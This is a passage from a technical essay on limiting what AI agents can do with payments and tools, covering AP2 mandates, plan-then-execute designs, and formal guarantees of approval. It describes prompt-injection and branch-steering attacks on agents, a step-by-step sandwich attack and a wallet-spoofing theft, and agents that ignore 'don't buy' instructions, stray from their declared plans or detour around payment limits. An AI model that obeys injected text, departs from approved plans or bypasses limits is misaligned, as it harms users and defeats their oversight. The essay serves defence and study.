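| Budget | At most $5,000 for all the orders together |
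| Execution date | No payments after 31 December |

The line-item constraint compares only product identifiers. If a dishonest shop shipped something else under the same identifier, its signed basket would be evidence of what it had promised.

AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model involved as a possible attacker. A manipulated agent may choose a bad product, but the constraints are supposed to limit the damage. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) makes the same distinction about the earlier version of AP2, which gave strong guarantees about the transaction but didn't control how the agent made its decisions.

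*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 48 threats to version 0.2 and rates eight as high risk. It concludes that valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted, because someone may have manipulated the agent before anyone signed. The agent drafts the constraints, so a manipulated agent could add an extra shop to the list of allowed merchants, and the user would have to spot it before signing. Approving a marketplace as the merchant leaves another gap, because a seller the user has never heard of may supply the goods.

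Aviv and colleagues tested these attacks on a system they built, because they could find no complete public deployment of AP2. Google has since brought the protocol to a large consumer product, its assistant Gemini. *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced on 17 November that Gemini would carry out tasks free of charge in six countries, with some new features starting in the United States. *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Gemini's purchases use AP2 and that users can set a hard spending cap in advance. Two days after the announcement, *Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles* (Rao and AssembleDebug, 2026) described a new page where users can review what Gemini has bought.

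### Linking a charge to a task

A list of purchases doesn't show whether the user authorised each one. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, gives the example of someone who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop records an order from the user's account, the agent company records the instruction not to buy, and the payment service records the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task.

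Luitel proposes giving each task a reference number that every company involved would store. The agent company would sign a record that ties this number to the user, the agent and the approved limits, and the shop would check those limits before accepting the order. A bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2026 would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records, but Luitel notes that it wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across companies.

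The shirt example is a stronger argument against standing account access than against AP2. The agent could buy the shirt because the shop accepted an access token that the user might have approved weeks earlier. A shop that followed AP2 would have required a checkout mandate, and the user had never signed one.

Luitel acknowledges that AP2 meets some of these needs, but objects that it doesn't determine who bears a loss, how long companies must keep their records or how anyone retrieves them. AP2's specification does leave retention, retrieval and dispute handling out of scope. It also doesn't specify how the agent turns a request into constraints. A mandate can therefore prove that the user signed a $30 limit, but someone would need the original request to check whether the agent understood it. Luitel wants the agent company to keep that request alongside the approved limits.

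### A currency swap that ends at its limit

Even when everyone enforces a limit correctly, someone may profit from pushing the outcome towards it. The profit is easy to calculate for currency exchanges on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) because a published formula sets the price.

Consider a pool that holds 1,000 ETH (ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) and 2,000,000 USDC, the digital currency tied to the dollar. Anyone can exchange one currency for the other. The pool charges no fee, and its program keeps the product of the two amounts constant:

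1,000 × 2,000,000 = 2,000,000,000

An agent wants to sell 10 ETH. The pool will then hold 1,010 ETH, so it must keep 2,000,000,000 / 1,010 ≈ 1,980,198 USDC. It pays out the rest, about 19,802 USDC.

Other trades may reach the pool first and change the price, so an approval of exactly 19,802 USDC would often fail. The user instead accepts a 1% tolerance, so the program must pay at least 0.99 × 19,802 ≈ 19,604 USDC or cancel the trade.

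On many blockchains, other people can see a trade before it runs and pay to put their own ahead of it. If an attacker first sells a ETH, the user will receive

2,000,000,000 / (1,000 + a) − 2,000,000,000 / (1,010 + a)

This equals the floor of 19,604 when a is about 5.06. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker sells 5.06 ETH to the pool for 10,075 USDC.
2. The user's trade runs, and the user receives 19,604 USDC for 10 ETH.
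3. The attacker buys back 5.06 ETH for 9,877 USDC.

The attacker ends up with the same amount of ETH and 198 more USDC, which is what the user lost. Traders call this a sandwich attack. The pool's program enforced the user's limit, and the trade satisfied it.

A different tolerance changes both the possible loss and how easily the trade fails:

| Tolerance | Least the user can receive | Earlier sale that pushes the user to this floor | Attacker's gain |
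|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19,782 USDC | 0.50 ETH | 20 USDC |
| 1% | 19,604 USDC | 5.06 ETH | 198 USDC |
| 5% | 18,812 USDC | 26.11 ETH | 990 USDC |

At 0.1%, an attacker can take little, but the trade will fail if anyone happens to sell slightly more than half an ETH first. At 5%, the trade will nearly always go through, but an attacker can take almost 1,000 USDC. Fees would reduce the attacker's gains and could make the smallest one unprofitable.

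A limit therefore guarantees the user only that limit. If someone else can profit by moving the price, the user should expect to receive the floor, not the quoted amount. The floor also has to come from the quote the user approved. If the software calculated it from the pool's price just before the trade, a manipulated price would lower the floor too.

The office's supplier can do the same thing more simply by raising its price to $15 if it knows about the $600 limit. AP2 makes this harder by putting the limit in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment companies, while the shop receives the checkout mandate. But a shop can see the limit if it acts as its own payment processor, and an agent might reveal its budget while negotiating. A shop could also discover the limit by quoting a high price and lowering it until the agent buys.

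The manager could add a limit based on prices the supplier doesn't control, such as 3% above the average at three other shops. This would still allow an ordinary rise across the market but stop a rise meant only for this buyer.

### Wallet previews that stopped being true

The floor in a swap works because the pool's program enforces it during the trade. A preview shown before the trade does not guarantee the result. Many cryptocurrency wallets simulate a transaction before the user signs it and display the expected result. The user sees E(c, s₀), but signing authorises E(c, s₁). Persson (2024) warned in *Transaction simulation, the good, the bad & the ugly* that the two can differ because the blockchain's state has changed, a program behaves differently in a simulation, or the result involves randomness.

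Thieves exploited the first of these differences in January 2025. Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes how the attack worked:

1. A fraudulent website invited the user to claim some free ETH.
2. The wallet simulated the transaction and showed that the user would receive a tiny amount.
3. Before the transaction ran, the attackers changed the state of the contract, the program on the blockchain that the transaction would call.
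4. The user signed, and the transaction emptied the wallet.

SC Media's *Transaction simulation spoofing attack targets cryptocurrency wallets* puts the reported loss at 143.45 ETH, then worth about $460,000.

The simulation was accurate when the wallet ran it, and the attackers didn't need to alter the transaction. The user had seen an expected gain but hadn't signed anything that required it. A limit that cancelled the transaction if the wallet's balance fell would have stopped the theft, provided software outside the attackers' control enforced it. Running the simulation again just before signing would only shorten the gap between simulation and execution, as a browser agent's last check before a click does.

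### Many small purchases

A limit on each purchase doesn't limit their sum. An agent that may spend $600 per order can place ten orders and spend $6,000, and every order will pass. If L is the limit for each payment, n the maximum number of payments and B the total budget, then

total spending ≤ min(n × L, B)

In the monthly version of the office order, 12 payments of $600 would come to $7,200, but the budget limits the agent to $5,000. To enforce a budget, AP2 requires the verifier to add each approved amount to a running total and reject any payment that would take the total over the maximum.

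Like a condition on a database record, the running total has to be checked and updated in a single step. Otherwise, two copies of an agent that each request $600 at the same moment could spend $1,200 under a budget of $1,000. Aviv and colleagues rate reusing a mandate as slightly more severe when several agents work together, because they can all present it at once.

For a single purchase, AP2 tells the agent not to reuse an open mandate unless it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. This limit depends partly on the agent following the rule, and AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker. Payment companies may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. A user who wants a firm limit of one purchase therefore needs a payment company that enforces it.

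Budgets also don't combine automatically. Someone who signs five separate mandates for $600 has approved $3,000, even if each one seemed small.

### "A reasonable hotel"

Some conditions are hard to express as numbers. One AP2 example is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can easily enforce the price, but somebody has to specify which seats count as close. Anyone who adds a new kind of constraint to AP2 must supply an algorithm for evaluating it, and there is no obvious algorithm for "a reasonable hotel".

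A traveller could use substitutes, such as a price of at most $180 a night, a location within a kilometre of the conference and a guest rating of at least 4 out of 5. A hotel above a nightclub might meet all three. The owner can also influence the price and rating by buying good reviews, or by advertising a room at $175 and charging a compulsory $40 fee at the desk. A limit on the total charge would cover the fee only if the hotel included it in the payment that the software checks.

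A language model could evaluate the hotel instead, and might detect complaints about the nightclub. But it would rely partly on text that the hotel controls, which could be misleading or contain hidden instructions. Aviv and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which malicious content changed how a shopping agent ranked products, despite AP2's signed mandates.

The traveller can also approve the hotel once the agent has found one. AP2 lets a merchant bring the user back to confirm a purchase, for example if the request didn't name a specific product. This replaces the limit with an exact approval, but the traveller has to be available, and a cheap room may sell out before they respond.

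For most trips, firm limits on the total cost and dates, plus a requirement for free cancellation, would probably be enough. The model could then choose any hotel that meets these conditions. It might still pick a bad one, but the traveller could cancel without losing money.

### Limits too wide to mean much

People who are tired of interruptions may set very wide limits, as many Claude Code users did when they allowed an interpreter to run any program. A manager, for example, could approve spending up to $5,000 with any seller. Software could enforce that limit perfectly, but the limit would permit nearly anything that a mistaken or manipulated agent might buy.

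The room a limit leaves is the difference between the limit and the total the buyer expects to pay. With the part at $14, the order comes to $560, so the office's $600 limit leaves $40. A limit of $5,000 would leave $4,440, all of which a dishonest supplier could try to take. If the part has cost between $13 and $14.50 over the past year, the $600 limit covers every normal price. A higher limit would rarely save the manager an interruption, but it would increase the possible loss.

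The recipient matters as well as the amount. Permission to pay up to $5,000 to the company's landlord is narrower in practice than permission to pay $100 to anyone, because an attacker can't easily become the landlord. A spending cap like Gemini's limits the loss, but on its own it doesn't specify what the agent should buy or from whom.

A wide limit can also hurt the user in a dispute. If the manager had signed a mandate for up to $5,000 with any seller and the agent bought $3,000 of the wrong parts, the seller could present the mandate as evidence that the manager had approved the purchase.

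## Plans fixed before any outside content is read

An agent can write its whole plan before it reads anything from outside, and ordinary software can then carry out only that plan. This prevents a manipulated agent from taking a step that nobody approved, such as emailing the company's customer list to a stranger. An approved spending limit doesn't prevent such steps.

### Separating the planner from the reader

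Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, call this plan-then-execute. The model lists its tool calls before any of them returns a result, and the results can't change the list. In a more flexible version, the model writes a program that can contain branches. That version builds on a 2023 proposal by Willison to use two models and keep the one that plans away from untrusted text. It works like this:

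1. The planner, a language model, sees the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes the whole program.
2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program line by line.
3. When a line needs something from a web page or document, the interpreter gives the content to a second model. This model is "quarantined", meaning that it has no tools. It returns a value in a required form, such as a number or a yes or no.
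4. The interpreter stores the value and moves to the next line. The planner never sees the page.

For the purchase in the office plan, the planner might write:

```
price = read_number("price of the part", supplier_page)
if 40 * price <= 600:
    buy(part, 40, supplier)
    mark_paid(order)
else:
    stop()
```

Suppose the supplier's page contains a hidden sentence telling the agent to email the customer list. The quarantined model might try to follow it, but it can only return a number, and the program has no line that sends email. An ordinary agent would read the same sentence while choosing its next action, so it could end up sending the email.

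The page can still supply a false number. If the quarantined model returns $14 and the shop charges $40, the program takes the branch that buys, and the company owes $1,600. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a similar example, in which an assistant must email today's schedule to the user's boss. Hostile text in the calendar can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the body of the email.

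The program also has to consist of specific calls. In *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) point out that fixing a high-level plan achieves little if a model then looks at the live page to decide how to carry out each step. The manager's four sentences would therefore need to be translated into calls before the agent opened the supplier's site. The supplier's installation script would still need pinning, because the program contains only the line that runs it.

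### Control-flow and data-flow integrity

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, define two properties an agent might have. Control-flow integrity means that every action the agent takes belongs to the plan it made from the user's trusted request. Data-flow integrity means that untrusted content cannot determine which branch of the plan runs or set the critical values in the plan's actions, such as an amount or a recipient.

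Emailing the customer list would violate control-flow integrity, because the plan contains no such step. Buying at $40 because of a false price would violate only data-flow integrity. Piet and colleagues compare this distinction to ordinary software, where some attackers make a program run their own code and others only change the data it works on.

Taken literally, data-flow integrity would rule out the office plan, since the supplier's price is supposed to decide whether the agent buys. Zingrillo and colleagues built a system that enforces a weaker rule. An outside value may choose a branch or fill in a parameter, but only within limits that the planner set beforehand.

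### When nothing enforces the plan

An agent can also write a plan, show it to the user and then choose each action as it goes, with the plan in view as a reminder. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested how closely three open models followed their plans when working this way. Their checker counted a run as faithful if the agent carried out all the checkable steps in order, even if it took other actions in between.

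| Type of task | Runs that kept to the plan |
|---|---|
| Simulated household tasks | 22–27% |
| Web tasks (Mind2Web) | 28–45% |
| Web tasks (WebArena) | 42–68% |
| Programming | 12–25% |

On the household tasks, the models followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5–21% of those with six or seven.

These rates are rough because the checker agreed only modestly with two human annotators, although the annotators agreed with each other about as little. The models were also fairly small, so the results may not carry over to the strongest current ones. But the measure is lenient where it matters most for an approval, because it allows extra actions. An agent that completed every step in order and also emailed the customer list would have passed. *From Plan to Action* (2026), a large study of programming agents, likewise found that the agents followed their instructed plans to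 varying degrees.

Making an agent follow a complete plan without revising it had mixed results. One of the models, DeepSeek-V4, completed 56% of the household tasks this way, compared with 48% when nothing enforced the plan. On WebArena, it completed 37% of tasks with the plan enforced and 47% without.

### Planning for a screen the planner can't see

A fixed program is easiest to write when every tool has a name and a known purpose. An agent that works by clicking and typing is harder to plan for. The planner has to write the program without information about whether the browser will be open, where the buttons will be or whether a cookie notice will cover them.

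Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by having the planner prepare for many possible screens. At each stage, the program prompts the quarantined model to describe the screen, checks the description against the expected situations, and takes the branch written for the one that matches. The resulting plans are much longer than those for AgentDojo, the set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks that Lilienthal and Hong used.

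| Average per plan | AgentDojo tasks | Tasks on a screen |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 5 | 41 |
| Branches | 4 | 40 |

Roughly half of a screen plan consists of fallbacks that don't run on any given occasion.

Foerster and colleagues report that the design keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. That figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had completed as an ordinary agent. With fixed plans, the system completed 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, and 31 (28%) on the first attempt. The first-attempt rate is more relevant to an agent that orders parts, because each failed attempt might still place an order. Most of the variation came from the quality of the planner, so newer models may well do better.

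### Branch steering

The more situations a plan covers, the more of its choices depend on what the agent reads. Suppose the office plan lets the agent buy from a second shop when the usual supplier is out of stock. A false out-of-stock notice would then send the order there. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, in which false content selects a step that the plan already allowed. Control-flow integrity doesn't prevent this, because the agent is still following the plan.

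A planner that adds fallbacks to make the agent more reliable therefore gives an attacker more to exploit. Foerster and colleagues tried to catch false content by comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying structure and by using a second model to check the first model's output. Their own attacks got past both checks, and broadening the checks disrupted more harmless tasks.

### Limits attached to each branch

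Zingrillo and colleagues left the false content alone and restricted what each branch can do. Their system, COBRA, sets and enforces the limits as follows:

1. The user approves descriptions of the tools and, where they exist, of the websites involved. COBRA stores their hashes, so a changed description needs a new approval.
2. The planner writes the program. If the request leaves out a critical value and authorises no source for it, COBRA asks the user before the program starts.
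3. Ordinary code lists every branch in the program. The planner, which still hasn't seen any outside content, then assigns each branch the sites, tools and values it may use.
4. When the program enters a branch, COBRA activates that branch's limits and keeps those of any branch around it. When the program leaves, the branch's permissions expire.
5. Two proxies, programs through which all web requests and tool calls must pass, compare each one with the limits in force and block any that don't fit.

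In the office, the buying branch might permit one order to one supplier, for 40 units of one product, totaling at most $600. A request with $1,600 in the total field would never leave the computer, whatever the quarantined model had output. The stopping branch would permit no orders. If the plan had a second shop as a fallback, false stock information could still send the order there, but the order would have to meet that branch's own limits.

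None of the 199 attacks on COBRA succeeded in a benchmark that Zingrillo and colleagues built, which has 101 tasks ranging from bank transfers to warehouse logistics. Attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against one with only a fixed plan, both measured on 74 attacks that those systems could attempt. When the researchers switched off the protection each attack was designed to test, 87.6% of attacks on COBRA succeeded.

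The benchmark counts an attack as successful when the harmful action breaks the limits in force at that moment. The 0% success rate is therefore good evidence that the proxies enforce the limits, but weaker evidence that a planner would choose the right limits for an unfamiliar task. If the planner had mistakenly set the office limit at $6,000, the proxies would have enforced that limit.

COBRA also kept 97% of the "benign utility" (the rate of completing tasks when nobody attacks) of a fixed plan without limits. The figure therefore measures only the effect of adding the limits, which blocked legitimate work in four of 138 harmless runs. A separate test compared COBRA with ordinary agents on 361 computer tasks, with up to five attempts each. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% of the tasks as an ordinary agent and 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA. Its rate fell most on spreadsheets,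 from 74% to 30%, but rose from 61% to 78% in a code editor. A small model completed 23.5% of the tasks alone and 36.8% with GPT-5 as its planner, so a company that now uses a cheap agent might gain both safety and performance.

### Effects that the limits don't cover

The proxies can check only what passes through them in a form they can interpret.

| What falls outside the limits | How it could arise in the office |
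|---|---|
| A value that the request doesn't contain | The shop's checkout request lists the product but not the total |
| The meaning of free text | A message goes to the right supplier but reveals the manager's budget |
| Other channels | An email program contacts the mail server directly, or a desktop program changes a local file |
| What a server does with a valid request | An email tool sends the message and keeps a copy, as `postmark-mcp` did |
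| Other operations on a permitted site, if COBRA has no approved description of the site | The agent changes the delivery address in the company's account |

A missing total would undermine the $600 limit, the most important one in the office plan, because COBRA would have to read the price from the screen, where a number in an advertisement or a review can look like the shop's own price. The manager would then need a payment company to enforce the limit, as AP2 allows.

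COBRA blocked all 19 attacks in a test of attacks that used web requests when it had descriptions of the sites. Without descriptions, it could restrict only which sites the agent contacted, and 14 of the attacks succeeded by misusing a permitted site. Few websites publish such descriptions, so Zingrillo and colleagues wrote a program that drafts them by exploring a site. Its drafts contained every operation needed for 18 of 25 web tasks. Someone still has to review each draft and update it when the site changes.

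Hidden effects on a server are harder to deal with. In another benchmark, 13 of 1,223 attacks used exactly the same tool call as the legitimate task, but the server did something different with it, so no check on the call could distinguish the attack from the task.

### When the document contains the steps

The most serious objection to fixed plans is that some requests can't be planned in advance. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give a definition that helps to identify them. Let D be the set of states the world might be in at the start, and T(d) the set of action sequences that would complete the task in state d. The task is data-independent if

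⋂ T(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

In words, at least one sequence of tool calls, ending in one response, works in every possible starting state. Booking a meeting room at a fixed time might qualify if the room is always free. The office purchase doesn't qualify, because the agent should buy at $14 and stop at $16. But the planner knows both options beforehand and can write a branch for each.

A planner can't specify every action in advance for "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app", an example from Costa and colleagues, because it has to write its program before it knows whether the list includes booking a flight or paying a bill. Moltbook's instruction to fetch a file every four hours and follow it has the same problem. A program fixed in advance could fetch the file but not follow its instructions.

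Piet and colleagues classified 860 tasks from WebArena, which simulates shops, forums and other sites. They judged that a program without any language model could complete 81% of the tasks, that the other 19% needed a quarantined model to interpret text, and that none needed a new plan along the way. But they never ran an agent on the tasks, and they assumed that every site had a complete and trustworthy programming interface. The existing interface of WebArena's forum supports only 33% of the forum's 129 tasks.

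In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found the opposite on 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. CaMeL, the fixed-program system that Foerster and colleagues based theirs on, completed none of the tasks with any of four models, though no attack on it succeeded. Without a defence, the same models completed between 10% and 60% of the tasks. Li and colleagues also found that only 6 of 97 tasks in AgentDojo require replanning, so a defence can score well there without ever changing its plan.

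Neither benchmark shows how common such requests are in practice, since Li and colleagues wrote all their tasks to require replanning. Some of the instructions these tasks depend on are also fairly predictable. For example, a checkout page may ask the user to log in first, and a planner that expected this could include a branch for it.

The agent can also stop after reading the document and propose a second plan. For the to-do list, it would read the entries and then ask whether to pay the electricity bill and book the flight. Li and colleagues excluded this option by telling the agents not to ask for confirmation. With a second plan, the user has to make another decision, and because the model proposing it has read untrusted text, the user would have to notice any false entry. That is feasible for a to-do list the user wrote but would be much harder for a supplier's 30-page installation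 guide.

### Repairing a plan that fails

Fixed plans also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a site being down. In *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) note that the rigidity that makes an agent predictable becomes a fault when the plan is wrong and the agent cannot revise it. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that web agents completed more of their subgoals with plans they had revised after exploring a site. But if an agent explores a site before planning, the site's content can influence the plan.

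In *Kaer*, Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) argue that a plan covering every possible failure becomes either too complex to analyse or too permissive to offer much protection. Their system starts with a short plan for a team of agents. If an agent can't finish its part, it reports a reason from a fixed list, and the planner sees nothing else the agent wrote. The planner then repairs the plan using a fixed set of changes, and software checks that the new plan stays within the user's policies. With eight reasons on the list, for instance, a hostile agent could send the planner only one of eight messages each time, so it couldn't send persuasive instructions.

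With GPT-5.6 Sol, Kaer blocked 92.3% of attacks and completed 64.3% of tasks. A rival defence that can replan only within its original policy blocked 69.8% and completed 54.3%, and a system with no defence blocked 35.0%. Most of the attacks that succeeded against Kaer used false results, as with the false price in the office, and did not interfere with the replanning.

However, a repaired plan differs from the one the manager read. Either the manager approves each repair, which brings back the interruptions, or the original approval covers any plan that satisfies the policies. With the second option, the manager should read the policies more carefully than the plan.

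### Can anyone review 40 branches?

Piet et al. and Foerster et al. both see an advantage in being able to inspect a fixed program before it runs. This is realistic for the office purchase, because the program has six lines and one branch. It is less realistic for a screen plan with 213 lines, even for a manager who can read code.

Counting a plan's branches understates how hard it is to review. A program with 40 yes-or-no branches in sequence can take 2^40 different paths, or about a trillion. If the program reaches each branch only when the one before it fails, there are just 41 paths. Real plans mix the two arrangements, but no one could check them path by path. Even checking each of the 40 branches once would take 22 minutes at 33 seconds per branch, the time people took over a single request with the clearest display in the study by Hossain and colleagues.

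*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a user study, gave people a list of steps in ordinary language that they could edit before the agent started. A short summary like this is easier to read than a program, but people then approve the summary and not the program that the software runs. If the same model writes both, a mistake in one may not show in the other.

Most of the 40 branches don't need a person's attention because they only close a cookie notice, try a second way of finding a button or wait for a page to load. The manager needs to know which lines can spend money, send information or change a record, and within what limits. Because the program is fixed, ordinary software can search it for every such line, including those in fallbacks that will probably never run. For the office purchase, the manager can read the resulting list in a few seconds, since it has two entries: an order for 40 units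 from one supplier, for at most $600, and one change to the order database.

A second program can check the same list against the company's rules, such as never paying an unknown seller. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend a verifier of this kind, which may be a person, another model or ordinary analysis software. The verifier can examine each payment line once, no matter how many paths lead to it.

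This works only if the program names its operations. A line that calls `buy` is easy to find, but a line that clicks whichever button the quarantined model picks could place an order or close a window. COBRA's limits help here too, because they apply to the requests a click produces. If the site has an approved description, software can list the operations each branch permits. Without one, the list for the supplier's site would contain only the site's address, and the manager would be approving anything the company's account can do there.

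## Can approval in advance guarantee anything?

A manager who approves a plan at 9:00 wants some assurance about what the agent will do at 9:20. Whether the approval provides it depends on what the manager wants assurance about and which changes it has to withstand, so a definition has to include both. Approving an action c guarantees a property P over a set S of possible states if running c in every state in S satisfies P:

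for every s in S, E(c, s) satisfies P

E(c, s) is again the set of changes that c makes in state s. P can be any condition on those changes, such as "the company pays at most $600" or "every change is within the permitted effect". If S includes a state in which the part costs $10,000, the guarantee has to hold there too, however unlikely that state is.

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) uses almost the same definition for computer programs. A program satisfies a policy of this kind if every run it could produce on any possible input is acceptable. In the paper's model, the input includes anything that becomes available only while the program is running, such as the price at 9:20.

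### Plans that may succeed and plans that must

Researchers who work on planning software make a similar distinction for actions with uncertain outcomes. *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) separates plans that might succeed from plans that are certain to succeed. Nau's *Lecture slides for Automated Planning* defines the difference by the paths that events could take once the plan starts.

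| Kind of plan | Definition | A plan for getting 40 parts |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least one path reaches the goal | Buy the parts today if they cost at most $600 |
| Strong | Every path reaches the goal | Collect 40 parts already reserved in the company's own storeroom |
| Strong cyclic | The plan may repeat steps, but it always has a chance of finishing, and it reaches the goal if it finishes | Check the price every morning and buy on the first day it is low enough |

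*Principles of AI Planning* (Helmert and Nebel, 2007) explains that one can treat the uncertainty as an opponent in a game. A strong plan is then a winning strategy, because it reaches the goal whatever the opponent does. A strong plan is the right standard when a hostile party controls the fetched content. The strong cyclic plan in the table would work well in an ordinary market, but a supplier who never lowered the price could keep the agent waiting forever.

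In *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, Cimatti and Roveri (2000) studied a stricter kind of plan, a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal despite the uncertainty. Costa and colleagues' data-independent tasks are similar, since one sequence of tool calls completes them in every possible starting state, but most plans worth approving need branches.

The same plan can be weak for one goal and strong for another. The office plan is weak if the goal is to get the parts, because the price may be too high. If the goal is only to avoid paying more than $600, the plan is strong, provided something enforces the limit.

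### The sceptical argument

A sceptic could argue that approval in advance never guarantees anything about effects:

1. What an action does depends on the state when it runs.
2. The approver knows only the state at the time of approval.
3. Other people can change the state in between.
4. Nobody can join the check and the action into a single step.
5. Therefore, approval guarantees nothing about the action's effects.

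*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes this problem for agents that manage cloud servers, where another process may change the network rules after a program has certified an action as safe.

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because they imply only that the effects can vary, not that they can vary without limit. The fixed program for the office purchase has no line that sends email, so a hostile page can't make it email the customer list. The sceptic would need a further premise, that every property worth guaranteeing fails in some state that could occur at 9:20.

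The premises themselves are true of many actions, but each remedy makes at least one of them false for part of an action.

**Effects depend on the state.** Pinning removes this dependence for the content of the supplier's script, but not for the price. It also means the manager misses any security fix the supplier publishes after 9:00.

An approver who knows only the state at the time of approval can still check a plan against the states that might occur later. *Soteria* (2026) has an agent write a plan with explicit branches, which software checks against a company's rules before the agent uses any tool. In one example, the plan looks up a reservation, cancels it if the customer booked within the past 24 hours, and otherwise refuses. The software rejects the plan without knowing anything about the particular reservation, because the plan omits a required check of whether the flight has been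 flown. This method requires someone to write the rules first, and the plan has to cover the situations that may arise.

The approver can also decide later, with more information. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* suggests approving limited exploration first and treating any wider access as a separate request. The office agent could download the script and read the price before it asked to run or buy anything. This would interrupt the manager a second time, and the price could still change after the second approval.

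**Other people can change the state.** A private folder, a locked database record or a shop's promise to hold its price can prevent this. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) proves that a robot starts an irreversible action only if the conditions for it are true, even if the model planned the action using false information. The proof assumes that outside events can change only certain facts, that the robot measures those facts immediately before each action, and that nothing changes between the measurement and the action. The last assumption may be reasonable on the moon, where few people can interfere with the equipment, but a hostile shop could change its page between an agent's check and its purchase. In an office, locking a record also blocks colleagues who may have good reasons to edit it.

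**The check and the action can be joined only if the service performing the action supports it.** A database does this when it updates a record only if the record's version is still current. *CONTINUITY* (2026) describes a prototype that uses up a single-use permit before making the change, but acknowledges that it relies on a simplified, in-memory model of a single step. Real services have their own ways of handling simultaneous requests and partial failures.

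These remedies also fail if the agent can reach the same effect by another route. *AID-Guard* (2026) aims to ensure that an approved request has either one effect or a certified finding of no effect. This works only if its checks cover every credential, network address and process that could cause the effect. When *CONTINUITY*'s developers opened an unchecked route in a test, the effect went through even though all the cryptographic checks on the normal route still worked. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) warns that an agent recovering from an error may find such a route by switching tools. In the office, a company card saved in the agent's browser would let the agent get around the payment company's $600 limit.

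### Four ways to get a guarantee

A guarantee is defined only in terms of c, S and P, so any remedy has to change at least one of them. Refusing to act is technically a change to c, but it is useful to treat it separately because it has its own drawbacks.

| Change | Examples | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink S, so that fewer states can occur | A saved script, a locked record, a price the shop has agreed to hold | Nobody can make useful changes either |
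| Refuse to run outside S | A hash check, a database update that requires the current version, a rejected Terraform plan | Delays and new approvals; a hostile party may be able to block the action |
| Weaken P, so that the approval promises less | A $600 limit in place of an exact price of $560 | Someone else can push the result to the limit |
| Restrict c, so that the action can do less | A fixed plan, limits on each branch, a program without network access | Some legitimate tasks fail |

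Refusal has a requirement that is easy to overlook. Let Q be the execution condition, and let c_Q be the action "run c if Q holds, and otherwise do nothing", with the check and the action joined. Then

E(c_Q, s) = E(c, s) if Q holds in s, and ∅ if it doesn't

where ∅ means no changes. For c_Q to guarantee P, c must satisfy P in every state in S where Q holds. If Q could fail, doing nothing must satisfy P too. Doing nothing satisfies "pay at most $600", but it doesn't satisfy "pay the rent by Friday". Software can therefore use refusal to prevent a bad payment, but not to ensure a necessary one.

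Reproducible builds provide evidence that the program with an approved hash came from source code that somebody reviewed. The manager needs this evidence because a guarantee can be true without anyone having a good reason to believe it. Reproducible builds don't fit into the table because they don't change c, S or P.

### The office plan, rewritten

Before 9:00, the agent's software downloads the installation script and everything the script would normally fetch. It saves these files in a protected folder, and the IT department reviews them and records their hashes. The software also reads the order record, which is "open" and at version 7. It then shows the manager this plan:

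1. Run the saved script if all the hashes match. Give it no network access, and let it write only to one new folder.
2. If the order record is still at version 7, change its status from "open" to "buying" in the same step. Otherwise, stop.
3. Request a price for 40 units from the usual supplier. Place one order if the total, including tax and delivery, is at most $600. Otherwise, change the status back to "open" and stop.
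4. When the payment company confirms the payment, change the status to "paid". If no answer arrives, leave it at "buying" and alert the manager.

The approval covers one attempt and expires at 10:00. The payment company enforces the amount, the payee and the limit of one payment, and the agent has no other way to pay. The database doesn't let colleagues cancel or edit an order while its status is "buying".

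This plan uses all four changes. The saved files and the "buying" status reduce the number of states that can occur. The agent stops if a hash or version has changed. The $600 limit guarantees less than an exact price would. The network block and the single permitted supplier restrict what the agent can do.

| What the 9:00 approval guarantees | What has to work |
|---|---|
| The script that runs is the one the IT department reviewed, or none runs | The hash check and the protected folder |
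| During installation, the script sends nothing over the network and changes no file outside its folder | The software that confines it |
| Under this approval, the company pays only this supplier, at most once and at most $600 | The payment company, and the absence of any other way for the agent to pay |
| The agent doesn't buy if a colleague changed the order after 9:00 and before its status became "buying" | The company's database |
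| The agent marks the order as paid only after the payment company confirms it | The software that runs the plan, and an honest confirmation |

These guarantees hold for any price, any page the supplier's site might send and any edit a colleague might attempt. They don't hold if an intruder controls the payment company or the company's own database, so S excludes those states.

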